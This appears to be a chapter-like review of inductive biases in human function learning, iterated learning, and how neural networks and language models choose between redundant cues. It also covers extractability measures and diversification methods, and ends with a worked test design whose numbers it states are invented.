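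Averages can also misrepresent how individuals learn. In *Component Learning in the Four-Category Concept Problem* (Trabasso and Bower, 1964), students who had to discover the role of colour improved from 55 per cent correct in the first five trials to 94 per cent by trials 46 to 50. The group's average rose fairly gradually, but the researchers argued that each person learned in a single step. In their earlier experiments with two categories, people's accuracy had stayed at the chance level of 50 per cent until they found the solution. If each person jumps from 50 to 100 per cent, with a 10 per cent chance of doing so on each trial, the average after ten trials is 83 per cent, even though every individual is at either 50 or 100 per cent.

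Letting birds leave the experiment once they succeed also distorts the average learning curve. *Categorization* notes that the later part of the curve then describes only the slower birds. Researchers can correct for this by lining up the individual curves at the point where each bird reached the target.

A test needs enough items to show reliably which cue an individual uses. Malhotra and colleagues used ten pictures of each kind in a test block, and counted people as colour users if they scored higher with colour alone than with shape alone. Under this rule, even someone who uses both cues is classified as a user of one. On average, each group clearly preferred one cue, but individual cases are less certain. Someone who chose between the cues at random would have an 11 per cent chance of following the same one in at least eight of ten conflict pictures.

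## Human function learning and its default hypotheses

In *function learning* experiments, people learn how one quantity depends on another, whereas the people and pigeons in the previous section sorted pictures into categories. In a typical trial, a person sees a bar whose length is the input x and adjusts the length of a second bar to predict the output y. During training, they then see the correct output. In the test that follows, they get no feedback, and some inputs lie outside the training range. Psychologists call predictions for those inputs *extrapolation*.

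Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of examples, so an extrapolation depends on what the learner assumes. Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) give the example of the sequence 9, 15, 21 in *The Human Kernel*. Most people would continue it with 27, but some rules that fit all three numbers give 149.5.

### Rising lines first

In the 1970s, the psychologist Berndt Brehmer found that people try hypotheses in a regular order, starting with a rising straight line, moving to a falling line if that fails, and only then considering curves. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) list related findings in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*. People learn rising lines faster than rising curves, do better with functions that only rise or only fall than with functions that change direction, and have particular trouble with cyclic functions.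 Even people's first answers in an experiment tend to follow a rising line, according to Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013) in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*.

In 1997, Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel also reported that people tend to extrapolate in straight lines. Their model, EXAM, stores the training examples and extends a straight line through those nearest to the new input. Suppose the true function is y = x²/100 and training stops at x = 70. The examples at 60 and 70 have outputs of 36 and 49, and the line through them gives 88 at x = 100, where the true output is 100.

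Such a learner has no hypothesis about the function as a whole. Straight extrapolations could therefore come from a preference for linear rules or from a habit of continuing the local trend. But people also favour particular lines. When they extrapolate from a linear function, their answers tend to be too low, which Jagadish and colleagues describe as a bias towards lines that pass through zero.

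### Answers that train the next learner

A person's answers reflect both the training examples and the person's own assumptions. *Iterated learning* helps to separate the two by using each person's test answers as the next person's training examples. Each learner in the chain adds a similar bias, while the influence of the original examples fades.

Suppose all the learners are Bayesian and share the same prior p(h) over hypotheses. Each one receives data d, picks a hypothesis h with probability p(h | d), and generates new data with probability p(d | h). Griffiths and Kalish proved that the hypotheses in such a chain converge to the prior, as *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts. The reason is that the prior reproduces itself. If one learner's hypothesis has the distribution p(h), the next learner's has the distribution

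Σ p(h | d)·p(d) = Σ p(d | h)·p(h) = p(h)

where both sums run over all possible data.

A small example shows how fast this can happen. The prior gives a rising line 80 per cent probability and a falling line 20 per cent. Each learner's data look either rising or falling, and they match the line that produced them 90 per cent of the time. The first learner sees falling data. The table gives the probability that each learner picks the rising line, both for this match rate and for one of 99 per cent.

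| Learner in the chain | Data match the line 90% of the time | Data match the line 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 4% |
| 2 | 54% | 8% |
| 3 | 66% | 13% |
| 5 | 76% | 21% |
| 10 | 80% | 37% |

Both chains are heading for 80 per cent, but clearer data slow the second one down.

Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish tested the prediction with people in 2007. They arranged 288 psychology students into 32 chains of nine. Each student trained on 50 examples with feedback, then answered 50 test items, half of them with new inputs. Those answers became the training examples for the next student in the chain, though the students did not know this. Eight chains each started from a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve and random pairs of numbers.

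By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising line, usually within a few generations. One had not settled, and three ended with a falling line. Two of those three had started from a falling line and the other from random pairs. All eight chains that started from a falling line passed it on at least once. These results fit a prior that gives most of its weight to rising lines and some to falling ones. The counts are only a rough guide to the weights, because the starting examples may still have influenced some chains after nine learners.

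### When a chain does not reveal the prior

In their 2013 paper, Griffiths and colleagues calculated how the number of examples affects the speed of a chain. In the simplest case, each learner estimates the mean of a normal distribution from m observations. The share of the original deviation from the prior mean that survives each step is

c = 1 / (1 + σ²/(m·τ²))

where σ² is the variance of the observations and τ² is the variance of the prior. If the two variances are equal, c is 0.80 with 4 observations and 0.976 with 40. After 11 learners, 9 per cent of the original deviation is left in the first case and 76 per cent in the second.

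They then ran chains that all started from a falling line. When each person trained on four examples, all five chains switched to a rising line, the fastest after one learner and the slowest after ten. When each person trained on 40 examples, three of the five chains still had a falling line after 11 learners. The same was true of three of the five chains in which each person saw four examples ten times each. Someone who took the last learner's answers as the prior would have been wrong about most of the chains with 40 training trials.

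Even a very long chain can mislead if the learners do not pick hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. Suppose the learners in the earlier example always choose the more probable line, and their data match the chosen line 90 per cent of the time. They choose the rising line after rising data and the falling line after falling data, when the rising line has a probability of only 31 per cent. Because errors are equally common in both directions, half of the chains end up with each line, which hides the 80 to 20 prior in favour of the rising line. If the prior were 95 to 5, the rising line would be more probable even after falling data, so every learner would choose it and the chains would exaggerate the preference.

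The proof also assumes that all the learners have the same prior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites evidence that similar dynamics emerge in learners that are not Bayesian, because they too are imperfect at learning and at reproducing what they learned. Agreement between chains is therefore evidence that the learners share a bias, but not that they follow Bayes' rule. The bias may come from earlier experience rather than being inborn.

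### Two bars that move together

In *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012) gave people two inputs that were redundant during training. Their experiment is the closest match in human function learning to the red circles and blue squares.

Participants saw two horizontal bars side by side and set the length of a third bar below them. Each bar could be anywhere from empty (0) to full (1), and no numbers appeared. In the 40 training examples, the lengths x and y of the two input bars lay on one straight line through the point (0.5, 0.5), so either length determined the other. If a guess missed by more than 0.04, the participant saw the correct length and had to match it. The test included a grid of 36 combinations in which the input bars varied separately, and 20 further items on the training line or its extension.

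The researchers excluded one of the 33 participants because that person's errors suggested they had not tried to learn. Ten of the remaining 32 ran out of time before finishing all five functions.

In the simplest function, the output equalled x. The training line made an angle of π/8, or 22.5 degrees, with the x-axis, so y moved only 0.41 times as far as x. Two rules that each use a single bar fit every training example:

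output = x

output = 0.5 + 2.41·(y − 0.5)

When x is 0.2 and y is 0.6, the first rule gives 0.20 and the second gives 0.74. Both lengths fall within the ranges people saw in training, but their combination is new. People followed x, and their answers differed from it by an average of 0.039 across the extrapolation items.

A weighted combination of the two bars would also have fitted the training examples. If the linear network from the section on theories received each bar's distance from 0.5, x would supply 85 per cent of its training output and y the other 15 per cent. Its output would be 0.28 in the example above, and would differ from x by about 0.1 on average over the whole grid. People came much closer than the network would to using x alone.

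Learners may have chosen x for several reasons. Copying a bar is simpler than multiplying its deviations from 0.5 by 2.41. The x bar also moved more, which probably made it more available. The y rule gives answers beyond the ends of the answer bar when y is below 0.29 or above 0.71. We cannot separate these explanations using this function alone.

The other four functions use both bars, but for each, a rule that uses only one bar fits the training line just as well. The second column below gives such a rule, calculated from the angle of the line. The errors are average distances from the function the researchers had in mind, on the same 0-to-1 scale.

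| Function | One-bar alternative | Error | Rotated function | Error when rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 + 2.41(y − 0.5) | 0.039 | 1 − y | 0.055 |
| Average of x and y | 0.5 + 0.71(y − 0.5) | 0.071 | Average of x and 1 − y | 0.151 |
| x times y | y(0.71 − 0.41y) | 0.092 | x times (1 − y) | 0.140 |
| Difference between x and y | 1.41 × the distance of y from 0.5 | 0.123 | Difference between x and 1 − y | 0.247 |
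| Larger of x and y | Larger of x and 0.71 − 0.41x | 0.046 | Larger of x and 1 − y | 0.130 |

If both bars are at 0.8, for example, their difference is 0, but the one-bar alternative gives 0.42. For all five functions in the first column, the average answers had roughly the shape of the intended function, and most individuals' answers fitted it better than any other candidate tested. People used one bar for the first function and both for the others, even when one was enough. Some described the rule correctly, for instance as the larger of the two values.

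As a control, Lucas and colleagues rotated the training points 90 degrees around the centre of the grid, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. A learner that extends straight lines from nearby examples, as EXAM does, should do equally well on the original and rotated functions. But the rotated rules are harder to put into words because they involve 1 − y, the empty part of a bar. People's errors were significantly larger for four of the five rotated functions, so their extrapolations depended on rules that are simple in terms of bar lengths. Similarly, a network's input format determines which rules are short for it.

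The exception was the rotated version of "output equals x", where the output equalled both 1 − y, a falling function of the bar that moved more, and 0.5 + 2.41(x − 0.5), a rising function of the other bar. By Brehmer's order alone, people should have favoured the rising rule, but their answers were close to 1 − y. At least in this case, the larger movement of one bar or the simpler slope mattered more than whether the function rose or fell.

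These results come from small groups. Each participant learned either the original or the rotated version of a function, and as few as 11 people completed some versions.

### Putting weights on the hypotheses

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people learn explicit rules or predict from similar examples. *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes* (Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues) proposes a model that does both, and *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) develops the approach.

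A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. Its *kernel* specifies how closely the outputs for two inputs should be related. One common kernel is

k(x, x′) = θ₁·exp(−‖x − x′‖²/θ₂²)

One kernel makes the outputs for nearby inputs similar, and its parameter θ₂ determines how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Other kernels produce only straight lines or only parabolas. The model gives each family of functions a prior weight, multiplies that weight by the probability of the training examples under the family, and averages the families' predictions in proportion to these products.

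For the experiment with two bars, Lucas, Sterling and Kemp took most of the weights from the earlier model and added three special rules. The weights don't quite add up to 1, so the model rescales them.

| Family of functions | Prior weight before rescaling |
|---|---|
| Rising linear | 0.5 |
| Falling linear | 0.4 |
| Quadratic | 0.09 |
| Smooth functions in general | 0.01 |
| Difference of the two bars | 0.001 |
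| Larger of the two bars | 0.001 |
| Product of the two bars | 0.001 |

A family that starts with a weight of 0.001 can still end up with the most weight. The linear families together start with 900 times the weight of the difference rule, but they cannot produce its V shape. If the difference rule makes each of the 40 training examples 19 per cent more probable than they do, it ends up with more weight than all of them combined.

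These weights do not explain why people followed x in the first function, because "output equals x" and its one-bar alternative are both rising linear rules. The choice between them depends on how the model spreads probability among rules of that kind. Lucas and colleagues centred the slopes on 1, which makes a slope of 2.41 less probable than a slope of 1.

The model's predictions were close to people's answers in most cases. The main exception was the rotated difference, where 2.41 times the ordinary difference between the bars fits all the training examples. The model used such multiples and predicted much more extreme answers than people gave. People may know the rule "difference between the bars" without readily considering multiples of it.

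The evidence supports the order of the weights better than their sizes. Rising lines outweigh falling ones by only 5 to 4 here, whereas *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation* (León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas, 2018) uses a ratio of 8 to 1, following later modelling work. The chains of students ended with 28 rising lines and 3 falling ones, which is closer to 8 to 1.

### Scatterplots and memory

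People seem much less inclined to extrapolate in straight lines when they can see all the examples at once. Wilson and colleagues asked 40 people to continue a sawtooth and a staircase from plots, and some continued the pattern. The researchers grouped the answers by type, and for the staircase they separated reasonable-looking answers from erratic ones partly by how long people took. Their experiment therefore shows that people can extrapolate such patterns, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do. In 2017, Schulz and colleagues reported that people can also learn functions that combine several simpler patterns.

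Another of Wilson and colleagues' experiments still showed a preference for simplicity. People ranked seven curves that all fitted the same five points. The curve with the best balance of fit and simplicity under a Gaussian process got 37 per cent of first places, while the three wiggliest curves got few. People also penalised overly smooth curves less than the Gaussian process did.

The difference from the experiments with bars could come from memory. A person who sees examples one at a time may remember only a few of them, and with fewer examples the prior has more influence. A scatterplot removes the need to remember them, but it also presents the problem differently. A direct test therefore has to vary memory load while keeping the display the same.

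León Villagrá and colleagues trained 322 people on 40 examples and then asked them to extrapolate to 40 more inputs. Some people saw bars, some saw a scatterplot whose points stayed on the screen, and some saw one whose points vanished after each trial. The average error was 0.19 with bars, 0.19 with vanishing points and 0.10 with lasting points. Keeping the examples visible reduced the error significantly, but using a scatterplot made no significant difference by itself.

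The kinds of error people made only partly supported the memory explanation. When the function was a shallow line, y = 0.7x + 0.2, people who had to rely on memory tended to drift towards y = x, as expected if the prior fills in for forgotten examples. The researchers modelled these people as remembering only the last five points. For a wavy function, this model predicted mostly rising lines, but many people continued with waves, often inaccurate ones. León Villagrá and colleagues suggest that people may remember the general character of a function better than its details. If so, a learner can forget most of the examples and still not fall back on a straight line.

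Recent experience can also change the default. In *Generalizing Functions in Sparse Domains*, León-Villagrá and Lucas (2019) showed people three points that did not determine a pattern and asked them to choose among six continuations. Without training, 58 per cent of 50 people chose one of the two wavy options, and only 10 per cent chose the rising line. The three points zigzagged slightly, and people apparently took this as part of the pattern instead of noise around a line. After training on three rising lines, 44 per cent chose the rising line, and after training on three falling lines, 53 per cent chose the falling one, though each group had only 16 or 17 people. In another experiment, people drew their own continuations. Drawings by people trained on wavy or jagged functions usually reflected their training, but a statistical classifier could not reliably identify people trained on lines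 from their drawings.

A preference for rising lines may come from experience. Jagadish and colleagues had a language model generate about 10,000 everyday prediction problems, such as estimating weight from calories consumed. About 75 per cent of the functions were linear, mostly with positive slopes and offsets near zero. A neural network trained on these problems reproduced the main human patterns, such as a lower average squared error for rising lines (0.53) than for falling ones (0.93). It also matched people's extrapolations better than a network trained on a hand-designed prior did.

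The researchers compared the generated problems with real datasets and found similar types of function in both. But a language model learns from what people write, and people may write more about relationships they find easy to understand. The generated problems could therefore reflect the human preference as well as the structure of the world that is supposed to explain that preference.

### The same questions for language models

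Prompting a language model with pairs of numbers gives it the same task. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that GPT-3 favoured increasing functions, and that examples in the prompt could shift this preference. So GPT-3 shared at least part of the human default.

Akata and colleagues gave newer open models, mainly from the Qwen-3 family, up to 49 examples of functions drawn from known Gaussian processes. With enough examples, the models' errors approached those of the ideal method for each kind of function. To identify the models' default assumptions, the researchers calculated how probable the models' predictions were under different kernels. For functions of one input, the predictions were most probable under a kernel that produces jagged curves, whereas people tend to favour smooth functions. With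 three or four inputs, the predictions were most probable under the smoothest kernel.

The result for one input may partly be an artefact. A rough kernel spreads probability over a wider range, which can make almost any answer look plausible. When Akata and colleagues applied their test to predictions from a smooth Gaussian process, the test wrongly classified them as rough. After a correction, smooth kernels fitted some of the language models' predictions better, although the models still seemed biased towards functions that vary over short distances.

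Fine-tuning on smooth functions moved the models' predictions towards smooth kernels. Training on correct answers tended to make predictions for jagged functions fit the tested kernels less well. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded accuracy, improved the fit for both smooth and jagged functions. So a model's default for numbers can depend on its latest training, as people's did in the experiment with three points.

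It is less clear whether ordinary transformers can match human extrapolation. *Beyond Transformers for Function Learning* reports that adding two inductive biases from cognitive models of abstract reasoning helped.

Iterated learning can also be run on a language model by inserting each answer into the next prompt. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran 100 chains of 12 steps with GPT-4 for each task. They tested single quantities, such as lifespans and the strengths of causes, rather than functions of the kind described above. In the lifespan task, GPT-4 predicted how long a man of a given age would live. The program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the prediction, and asked again. The resulting distributions resembled those from experiments with people.

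In another task, GPT-4 saw the outcomes of 10 coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. Its prediction set the chance of heads in the next 10 simulated flips. Most chains ended close to all heads or all tails, as they had in similar human experiments. This result is odd because, taken as a prior, it would mean that GPT-4 expects most coins to be extremely biased.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose a model has no preference and just repeats the proportion it sees. After 3 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 30 heads in 100, and the next 10 flips may by chance produce 2 or 4. The proportion wanders until it reaches 0 or 10 heads, where it can no longer change. Because the average number of heads stays constant while it wanders,

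P(chain ends at all heads) = heads in the first sample / 10

A chain that starts with 3 heads therefore ends at all heads 30 per cent of the time, and one that starts with 7 does so 70 per cent of the time. The procedure produces these extremes, and Cui and Yu call the result a false prior.

They propose starting chains from different values, since a genuine prior should produce the same final distribution each time. GPT-4o mini's final distributions depended on the start and closely matched the formula. The final distributions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku did not, and centred on a fair coin. GPT-4o always drifted to all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, so a consistent endpoint does not guarantee a meaningful prior. In the lifespan task, every model they tested reached a similar distribution from every start. These models date from 2024, and newer ones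 may behave differently.

The 2007 experiment with students included a check of this kind, because its chains started from four different sets of examples. Most chains reached a rising line whichever set they started from, which would not happen if learners only copied their examples. The later chains with 40 training trials would have failed this check, since six of the ten were still on the falling line they started with when the experiment stopped.

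## Predicting the cue before training and designing the test

Before training a network on the ambiguous data, a researcher can predict which cue it will adopt by measuring how easy each cue is on its own. The experiments on image networks suggest four such measurements, and work on pretrained language models adds a fifth.

| Measurement | Cost | Where it ranked cues correctly | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
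| Decodability in the untrained network | One linear classifier per cue | Colour, shape and texture in two image networks | When a linear classifier reads all the cues perfectly, or none of them |
| Speed of learning when only that cue is informative | At least one training run per cue | Scattered pixels against symbols | When the cue learned first is much less predictive |
| Smallest network that learns the cue | Many training runs per cue | Colour, scale, shape and orientation in a residual network | When a simple cue is very faint |
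| Signal strength or area in the picture | No training | Amplified against plain cues, large against small objects | When cues of different kinds have the same area |
| Extractability from a pretrained model | Several fine-tuning runs per cue | Grammatical against surface features in 20 tasks | When prompting replaces fine-tuning |

Hermann and Lampinen recommend forecasting from decodability, which is how accurately a linear classifier can read each cue from the untrained network, because it takes little compute. Scores can be compared only within one network, because the architecture affects them. In images of large letters made of small ones, a linear classifier read either the large or the small letter with more than 60 per cent accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer before training, but with only about 25 per cent from ResNet-50. For images, they checked the forecast only against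 what the trained networks represented, not against the answers the networks gave.

Learning speed is closer to what happens in training, and Lim and colleagues estimate it without training on each cue separately. Let g be the list of labels (+1 or −1) that a cue assigns to a set of pictures, and let K be the table of the neural tangent kernel's values for every pair of pictures. Then

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖²·‖K‖)

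where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Take the linear network with colour of strength 2 and shape of strength 1, and one picture of each combination of colour and shape. Colour scores 0.97 and shape 0.24, the same ratio of 4 to 1 as their shares of the output. The pictures must include red squares and blue circles. On the training pictures alone, both cues assign the same labels and therefore get the same score.

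Network size and area can each miss a difference between cues that the other detects. The smallest network that can use a red tint stays about the same size however faint the tint is. Area would predict a tie between Wolnitza and Dellen's pattern and symbols, which both covered 27 pixels, but the networks followed only the pattern.

### Extractability in pretrained language models

Researchers had found that they could identify who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90 per cent accuracy, yet fine-tuned copies of BERT often relied on shared words instead. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the cue a model uses depends on how easily it can extract each cue after pretraining and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide against the spurious one.

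They measured extractability by description length, a method from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which found it more stable and informative than a classifier's accuracy. The researcher divides labelled examples into blocks, trains a classifier on the blocks so far, and records how well it predicts the next one:

description length = Σ −log₂ P(right label, according to a classifier trained on earlier blocks)

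Suppose there are blocks of 100, 100 and 200 examples. The first block takes 1 bit per label, or 100 bits, because the classifier has to guess. If it then gives the right labels a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.99 in the third, the total length is 118 bits. For a harder cue, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the total length is 277 bits. Lovering and colleagues divide the spurious cue's total length by the core cue's, so a ratio above 1 means that the core cue is easier to extract. They trained the whole model for this measurement, so it measures how quickly the model learns a cue when it starts from pretrained weights.

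They first tested the idea on a small network without pretraining. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers, and the spurious cue was whether it contained a 2. The core cue was one of four properties, from "contains a 1" to "the first and last numbers are equal". At first, every training sequence had both cues or neither. They then replaced between 0.1 and 50 per cent of the sequences with ones that had only the spurious cue and were labelled 0.

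When the core cue was "contains a 1", which was slightly easier to extract than the spurious cue, 0.1 per cent was enough for the network to make no errors. When the core cue was that the first and last numbers matched, the network still made errors after many such examples. This cue's description length was 398 kilobits, compared with 0.37 kilobits for the spurious cue. Listing the 200,000 labels would take only 200 kilobits, so the classifiers must have been confidently wrong about many of them. For very hard cues, the measure therefore partly reflects overfitting.

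The main experiment used 20 sets of 2,000 sentences. The core cue was whether a sentence obeyed a grammatical rule, such as subject-verb agreement, and the spurious cue was a property such as length, tense or the presence of certain words. For each set, the researchers found the smallest share of spurious-only sentences at which a model classified almost perfectly. They then correlated this share with the extractability ratio.

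| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The easier the core cue was to extract, the less evidence the models needed to use it. When the core cue was easier to extract than the spurious cue, the models classified spurious-only sentences correctly even if the two cues had always occurred together in fine-tuning. This is the most direct support for using extractability to predict the result of ambiguous training.

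Lovering and colleagues tested the language models on only one of the two conflict combinations, because sentences with only the core cue were often difficult to construct. A model that outputs 0 for spurious-only sentences may therefore be following the core cue or requiring both cues. Each result also came from only three seeds, and the researchers say they did not establish causation. They suggest making a cue more extractable through an intermediate round of training and checking whether the model then adopts it more readily.

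All these models date from 2020 or earlier. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the result to reinforcement learning. The cue a model adopts from a prompt is harder to predict, because prompting has no learning curve to measure. Si and colleagues note that extractability does not carry over straightforwardly to prompting.

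### Looking for cues that nobody listed

These forecasts only rank cues that someone has already named. To find others, a researcher can train several classifiers that agree on the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled data, then examine the items they disagree on.

In *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022), the first classifier trains normally. The second minimises

Σ (loss on labelled items) + α·Σ −log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

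where the second sum runs over the unlabelled items, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to label 1, and α sets the importance of disagreement. If the first classifier gives a red square a p₁ of 0.95, the penalty is 2.35 when the second also answers 0.95, but only 0.10 when it answers 0.05. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that if the first classifier follows one of two equally predictive cues, the second will follow the other, provided that the unlabelled items contain the cues in new combinations.

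Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several output layers, called heads. They avoid rewarding disagreement directly, because a head could simply reverse another head's answers on the unlabelled items while using the same cue. Their objective is

Σ (training loss of head i) + λ₁·Σ I(head i; head j) + λ₂·Σ D(answers of head i ‖ expected answers)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one head's predictions depend on another's. D keeps each head's mix of labels close to an expected mix, which stops a head from giving every unlabelled item the same label. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two terms.

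In the example of red circles and blue squares, if the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of all four combinations, the colour and shape rules have a mutual information of 0, because knowing one rule's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Every other pair of the four rules scores higher, for example 0.31 bits for "colour" and "both". But if the set contains only red squares and blue circles, the colour and shape rules always give opposite answers, and their mutual information is 1 bit. Two identical colour heads also score 1 bit, so the objective no longer favours finding both cues. Pagliardini and colleagues' penalty would still work on this set, since it rewards opposite answers.

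Both methods can recover cues that ordinary training ignores. On digits whose colour always matched the label, the better of Pagliardini and colleagues' two classifiers reached 90.2 per cent accuracy when colour became random, against 12.3 per cent for ordinary training. On a version of Waterbirds without conflicting images, Lee and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4 per cent, against 34.8 per cent for two networks trained independently. They chose between the heads by labelling the 16 items on which the heads disagreed most. A training step took about twice as much time and memory as usual.

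Those disputed items are more useful than the accuracy for finding an unknown cue. Suppose two heads disagree mostly about cartons without a watermark. The researcher can guess that one head uses the watermark, and test this by adding and removing it. Lee and colleagues also used heat maps of the regions that affected each head's answer. On pictures of a digit joined to a vehicle, one head used the digit and the other the vehicle. This shows that both rules can be learned, but not which one an ordinarily trained network would adopt. To find out, the researcher has to check which head's answers match that network's on the disputed items.

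The choice of unlabelled data causes several failures. If the unlabelled items are easy to tell apart from the training data, the second classifier can use the same cue as the first and reverse its answers whenever an item looks unfamiliar. When Pagliardini and colleagues tested pictures of digits joined to vehicles, accuracy rose from 50 to 73.3 per cent with unlabelled pictures from the test distribution, but only to 58.0 per cent when the unlabelled pictures showed other objects instead of vehicles. The second classifier also cannot find another cue if only one rule fits the training data.

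*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) proves that even with as many diverse classifiers as unlabelled items, it is possible that none does better than guessing. Diversification methods still need the learner's inductive bias to guide them towards sensible rules, even though they are meant to escape that bias. Which unlabelled data work best also depends on the learner.

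Later work has addressed parts of this problem. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate unlabelled set. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) examines the loss itself. A count of disagreements has no useful gradient for training, so researchers use smooth substitutes. Marchant and colleagues prove that two common substitutes can reach their optimum without maximising actual disagreement, and note that Pagliardini and colleagues' loss is not guaranteed to maximise it either. Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that has this guarantee, and it found more disagreement in almost 80 per cent of the settings they tested. They used it to estimate errors and detect harmful changes in data, so its value for finding cues is still untested.

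*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs about 30 per cent of the training images and trains heads to agree on the clean images and disagree on the blurred ones. This method helps a system recognise unfamiliar inputs but is less promising for finding cues, because blur is easy to detect and the heads could disagree about blurred images while using the same cues on clean ones.

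### What internal evidence adds

A linear readout can show that a network represents a suspected cue, but researchers have to fit it on pictures where the cues vary separately. Suppose they train one to recognise shape from the linear network's two inputs, using only red circles and blue squares. Gradient descent gives it the same 80 to 20 mixture of colour and shape as before. The readout appears to recognise shape perfectly on the training pictures, but it relies mostly on colour, so it labels every red square a circle and every blue circle a square.

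Even when a properly fitted readout can decode a cue, the network may not be using it. Hermann and Lampinen could decode an easy cue fairly well when it was useless for the task, but could decode the hard XOR cue reliably only when the network was using it. Failing to decode a hard cue may therefore be more informative than decoding an easy one. A cue can even become easier to decode as the network relies on it less. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that methods designed to stop models using spurious cues made those cues easier to decode.

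Testing whether a network uses a cue requires an intervention. For a red square, researchers could replace the part of the activation that encodes red with the corresponding part from a blue square, and leave the rest unchanged. If the answer changes from 1 to 0, the network was using colour on that picture. If it doesn't change, the network may still use colour through another direction in its activations, or shape alone may be sufficient, as under the "either" rule. Replacing shape alone, and then both cues together, would help distinguish these possibilities. A useful control is to change the activation by a similar amount in an unrelated direction, since any large change might disrupt the network.

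These interventions can help explain a behavioural result, for example by showing whether a network that ignores shape has lost the information about shape or still has it but doesn't use it. They do not replace the conflict test, because the researcher still needs to know how the network responds to real inputs in which the cues conflict.

### A complete test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether learning speed or the size of the smallest network better predicts the choice between colour and shape. The training set contains red circles labelled 1, blue squares labelled 0 and green triangles labelled 2. The third class allows the network to give a red square a label, 2, that matches neither its colour nor its shape. The numbers that follow are invented.

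The researcher first trains separate networks on each cue, with the other cue shuffled. Colour takes 4 passes through the data to reach 99 per cent accuracy, and shape takes 12. The researcher makes the colours paler until colour also takes 12 passes, then checks that a smaller network can still learn colour than shape. The two measurements now make different predictions, which the researcher writes down before training on the ambiguous data:

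- If network size decides, most runs will follow colour.
- If speed decides, about as many runs will follow shape as colour.

The plan also counts a run as following a cue if at least 90 per cent of its answers match that cue on red squares and, separately, on blue circles. The test contains 200 of each, with colours as pale as in training, so that neither cue is stronger than it was when the network learned it. It also contains grey circles and red smears, which each carry only one cue. If the networks trained on one cue can't classify these items, the items are too unfamiliar to be informative.

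The number of runs matters because a minority of seeds may adopt the other cue. If a share q of runs does so, the probability that n runs include none of them is

P(miss) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If 20 per cent of runs fall in the minority (q = 0.2), the probability of seeing none of them is 0.512 with three runs, 0.107 with ten and 0.044 with fourteen. Fourteen is the smallest number of runs that gives at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. A minority of 5 per cent would require 59 runs. Even if all ten runs in a study the size of Scimeca and colleagues' follow colour, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of runs that would not follow colour is 26 per cent.

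The researcher trains 14 networks and records all three possible answers. To save space, the table groups runs that behaved alike, but a published result should list each seed.

| Runs | Red squares: answers 1 / 0 / 2 | Blue circles: answers 1 / 0 / 2 | Grey circles: answer 1 | Red smears: answer 1 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 97 / 2 / 1% | 3 / 96 / 1% | 35% | 98% | Colour |
| 2 | 4 / 95 / 1% | 94 / 5 / 1% | 97% | 31% | Shape |
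| 1 | 96 / 3 / 1% | 95 / 4 / 1% | 96% | 97% | Either |

If the test had used only red squares, the last run would have counted as following colour. Pooling all the conflict answers would give 80 per cent for colour and hide the differences between runs.

Eleven of the 14 runs followed colour, as the size forecast predicted. If each run had an even chance of following colour, the probability of 11 or more doing so would be 0.029. This result is good evidence against an even split, but the estimate of colour's share is rough, with a 95 per cent interval from 49 to 95 per cent.

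It is also weaker evidence against speed in general. Both cues took 12 passes to reach 99 per cent accuracy, but colour may have been ahead after two or three, when the network was forming its preference. Matching the cues on description length would be stricter because it covers the whole learning curve. The researcher could then repeat the test at several levels of paleness, with a new forecast for each, to find where the preference switches from colour to shape.
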